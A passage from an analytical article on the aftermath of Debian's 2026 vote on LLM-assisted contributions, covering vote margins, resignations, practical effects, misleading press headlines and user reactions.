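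In the quoted remarks, Haber does not explain what the mess was. It could have been the eight overlapping texts, the corrected ballot or the quarrel itself. Members who had said in February that a vote was premature could take the remark as agreement.

Option 5 sets no date for a review, so nobody has to reopen the question in August 2028, two years after the vote. Any Developer can reopen it sooner if enough others second the proposal.

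According to Ludditus, Lucas Nussbaum also regretted that the winning text does not acknowledge the legitimate concerns about AI. Slashdot reports this regret without naming Nussbaum. Nussbaum's proposal, Option 2, began with a list of such concerns. Nussbaum also wanted Debian to find ways to accommodate the members who lost the vote.

Nussbaum calculated that the community had split 64 to 36 between the winner and the more popular ban, Option 7, and 61 to 39 between the winner and the most popular proposal to discourage LLM use. These figures leave out voters who ranked the two options equally, and they agree with the tally in Debian's *vote 002 results* (2026). The second split matches the result for Option 8. Option 6, which also advises people to avoid LLMs, did better than Option 8 overall, but the split between it and the winner was similar, at 62 to 38 in the winner's favor.

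### How many people left

As of early December 2026, Le Gonidec's resignation appears to be the only publicly documented one over the vote. Haber wrote of "contributors" in the plural, and may have known of other resignations or only expected them. Members can also announce their departure only on the private list.

Joey Hess wrote that he would be leaving Debian soon if he had not left twelve years earlier, so he does not count among the members who left in 2026. He left because Debian had become too slow to change, and he fears that LLMs will entrench its tedious rules.

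Other claims about departures are predictions. In February Lieberman-Berg thought a vote might split the project. Two days before voting closed, Hertzog expected some members to leave if Debian accepted LLMs and others to stop contributing if it banned them. Only one resignation is known, which is far from a schism. But a disheartened member can stop uploading without resigning, and colleagues may not notice until a package has gone months without attention. Haber's claim that either result would have driven people away is plausible but impossible to check, because only one result happened.

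*New Debian Developers and Maintainers (July and August 2026)* (Giraud, 2026) lists one new Developer and eight new Debian Maintainers. Maintainers are not full members but can upload particular packages without a sponsor. One of the eight was Jesse Rhodes, who, with Geiger, had submitted the proposal for a ban. Rhodes may have become a Maintainer before the result, so the appointment doesn't show how Rhodes reacted to it.

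The next leader election, due in spring 2027, should give a rough check on departures, because Debian publishes the number of eligible voters. A drop of several dozen from August's 1,045 would be noticeable, but the usual arrivals and retirements could hide a loss of five or ten.

No one appears to have announced a breakaway version of Debian. An earlier dispute over systemd, the program that starts and supervises other programs on most Linux systems, did produce one, called Devuan, according to besthub.dev's *Debian’s ‘Zero‑AI’ Stalemate vs. Gentoo’s Decisive Ban*. Opponents of LLMs would have a harder job than Devuan's developers, who had to remove one component and adapt the packages that relied on it, because LLM-written code reaches Debian through the kernel and other upstream programs.

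### Practical consequences up to December 2026

Very little is on record. Between September and early December 2026, nobody appears to have reported any of the following as a result of the vote:

- a change to Debian's policy manual or packaging tools, or a standard label for disclosure
- a dispute over an upload that turned on the new policy
- a new resolution, or the further statement Hertzog wanted on a maintainer's right to refuse LLM work
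- a public response from the Project Leader, Sruthi Chandran
- a change of rules at Ubuntu or another system built on Debian

Some of these things may have happened without attracting attention. Debian's teams settle many matters in bug reports and on their own mailing lists, and the press would rarely cover a disagreement over one patch.

The quiet is also unsurprising because the winning text, Option 5, unlike Options 1 and 3, gives no team a document to revise or a rule to enforce. A packager who was using an agent in July could keep using it the same way in September if they were already reading and testing its output.

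Pogorelec singles out the provisions on confidential material, bulk changes and copyright as ones that "do bite". The one on confidential material is the most likely to change everyday work. A member of the security team who used to paste embargoed bug details into a hosted assistant should now stop, unless someone has authorised it. Outsiders can't see whether people have changed this habit, because a conversation with an AI service leaves no trace in Debian's archive.

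### What the headlines got wrong

Several reports implied that Debian had kept AI-written code out until the vote and then let it in. Goodtech's *Coup de théâtre chez Debian* (2026), on a French technology site, described generative AI as "désormais officiellement autorisée" (now officially authorised). It's FOSS wrote that Debian had "now officially voted to allow" it.

These reports correctly say that contributors may use the tools, but wrongly suggest that this was new, since Debian had never had a project-wide ban. When Vaz raised the question in 2024, Brockmeier reported that few contributors supported one. After Nussbaum's draft stalled, LWN's *Weekly Edition for March 12, 2026* (2026) carried the headline "Debian decides not to decide on AI-generated contributions". Meanwhile, people were using LLMs for Debian work, as Benencia openly did in July.

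The title of besthub.dev's article is similarly misleading. "Zero-AI" suggests a policy, but the article describes a project that had none and whose teams had to cope by themselves. One of its examples is that Debian restricted public access to its package-testing service after AI companies' crawlers overloaded it. The restriction kept crawlers off a website and had nothing to do with whether people or AI wrote the packages being tested, though a hurried reader could easily confuse the two.

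The Verge's headline, *Debian won’t ban AI code from its Linux distribution*, is right that Debian declined a ban, but it implies a much broader ban than any that was proposed. Even the two proposed bans exempted upstream code. The article's opening sentence is more precise, referring to developers' own contributions.

It's FOSS also expected Debian's decision to set a precedent for other projects. Debian is large enough that some may well follow it, but they can also model their rules on the earlier and firmer ones of Fedora, the Linux kernel or LLVM.

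### Users' reactions

Readers who replied to It's FOSS on X called Debian "Slopian" and "debAIn", and some talked about switching to BSD, a family of free operating systems with their own kernels. These replies show anger, but they don't show how many people stopped using Debian.

One commenter on Slashdot wanted Debian to resist AI in the software its members write themselves, but cared less about its use in packaging. No option on the ballot treated the two differently. A rule that did would have restricted AI in a tool like lintian, where a model might write hundreds of lines, but allowed packagers to use a model to repair a build file.

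Another commenter suggested that a project could avoid LLM code in the kernel by staying on an old version. Others replied that this would not work for long because old versions need security fixes, and the kernel's developers now prepare some of those with LLMs. By one commenter's estimate, version 6.12 is the last long-supported kernel without AI code, and by 2040 it will have gone four years without patches. Anyone who wanted to keep it free of AI code would have to write every later fix without looking at the official ones and add support for new hardware by hand.
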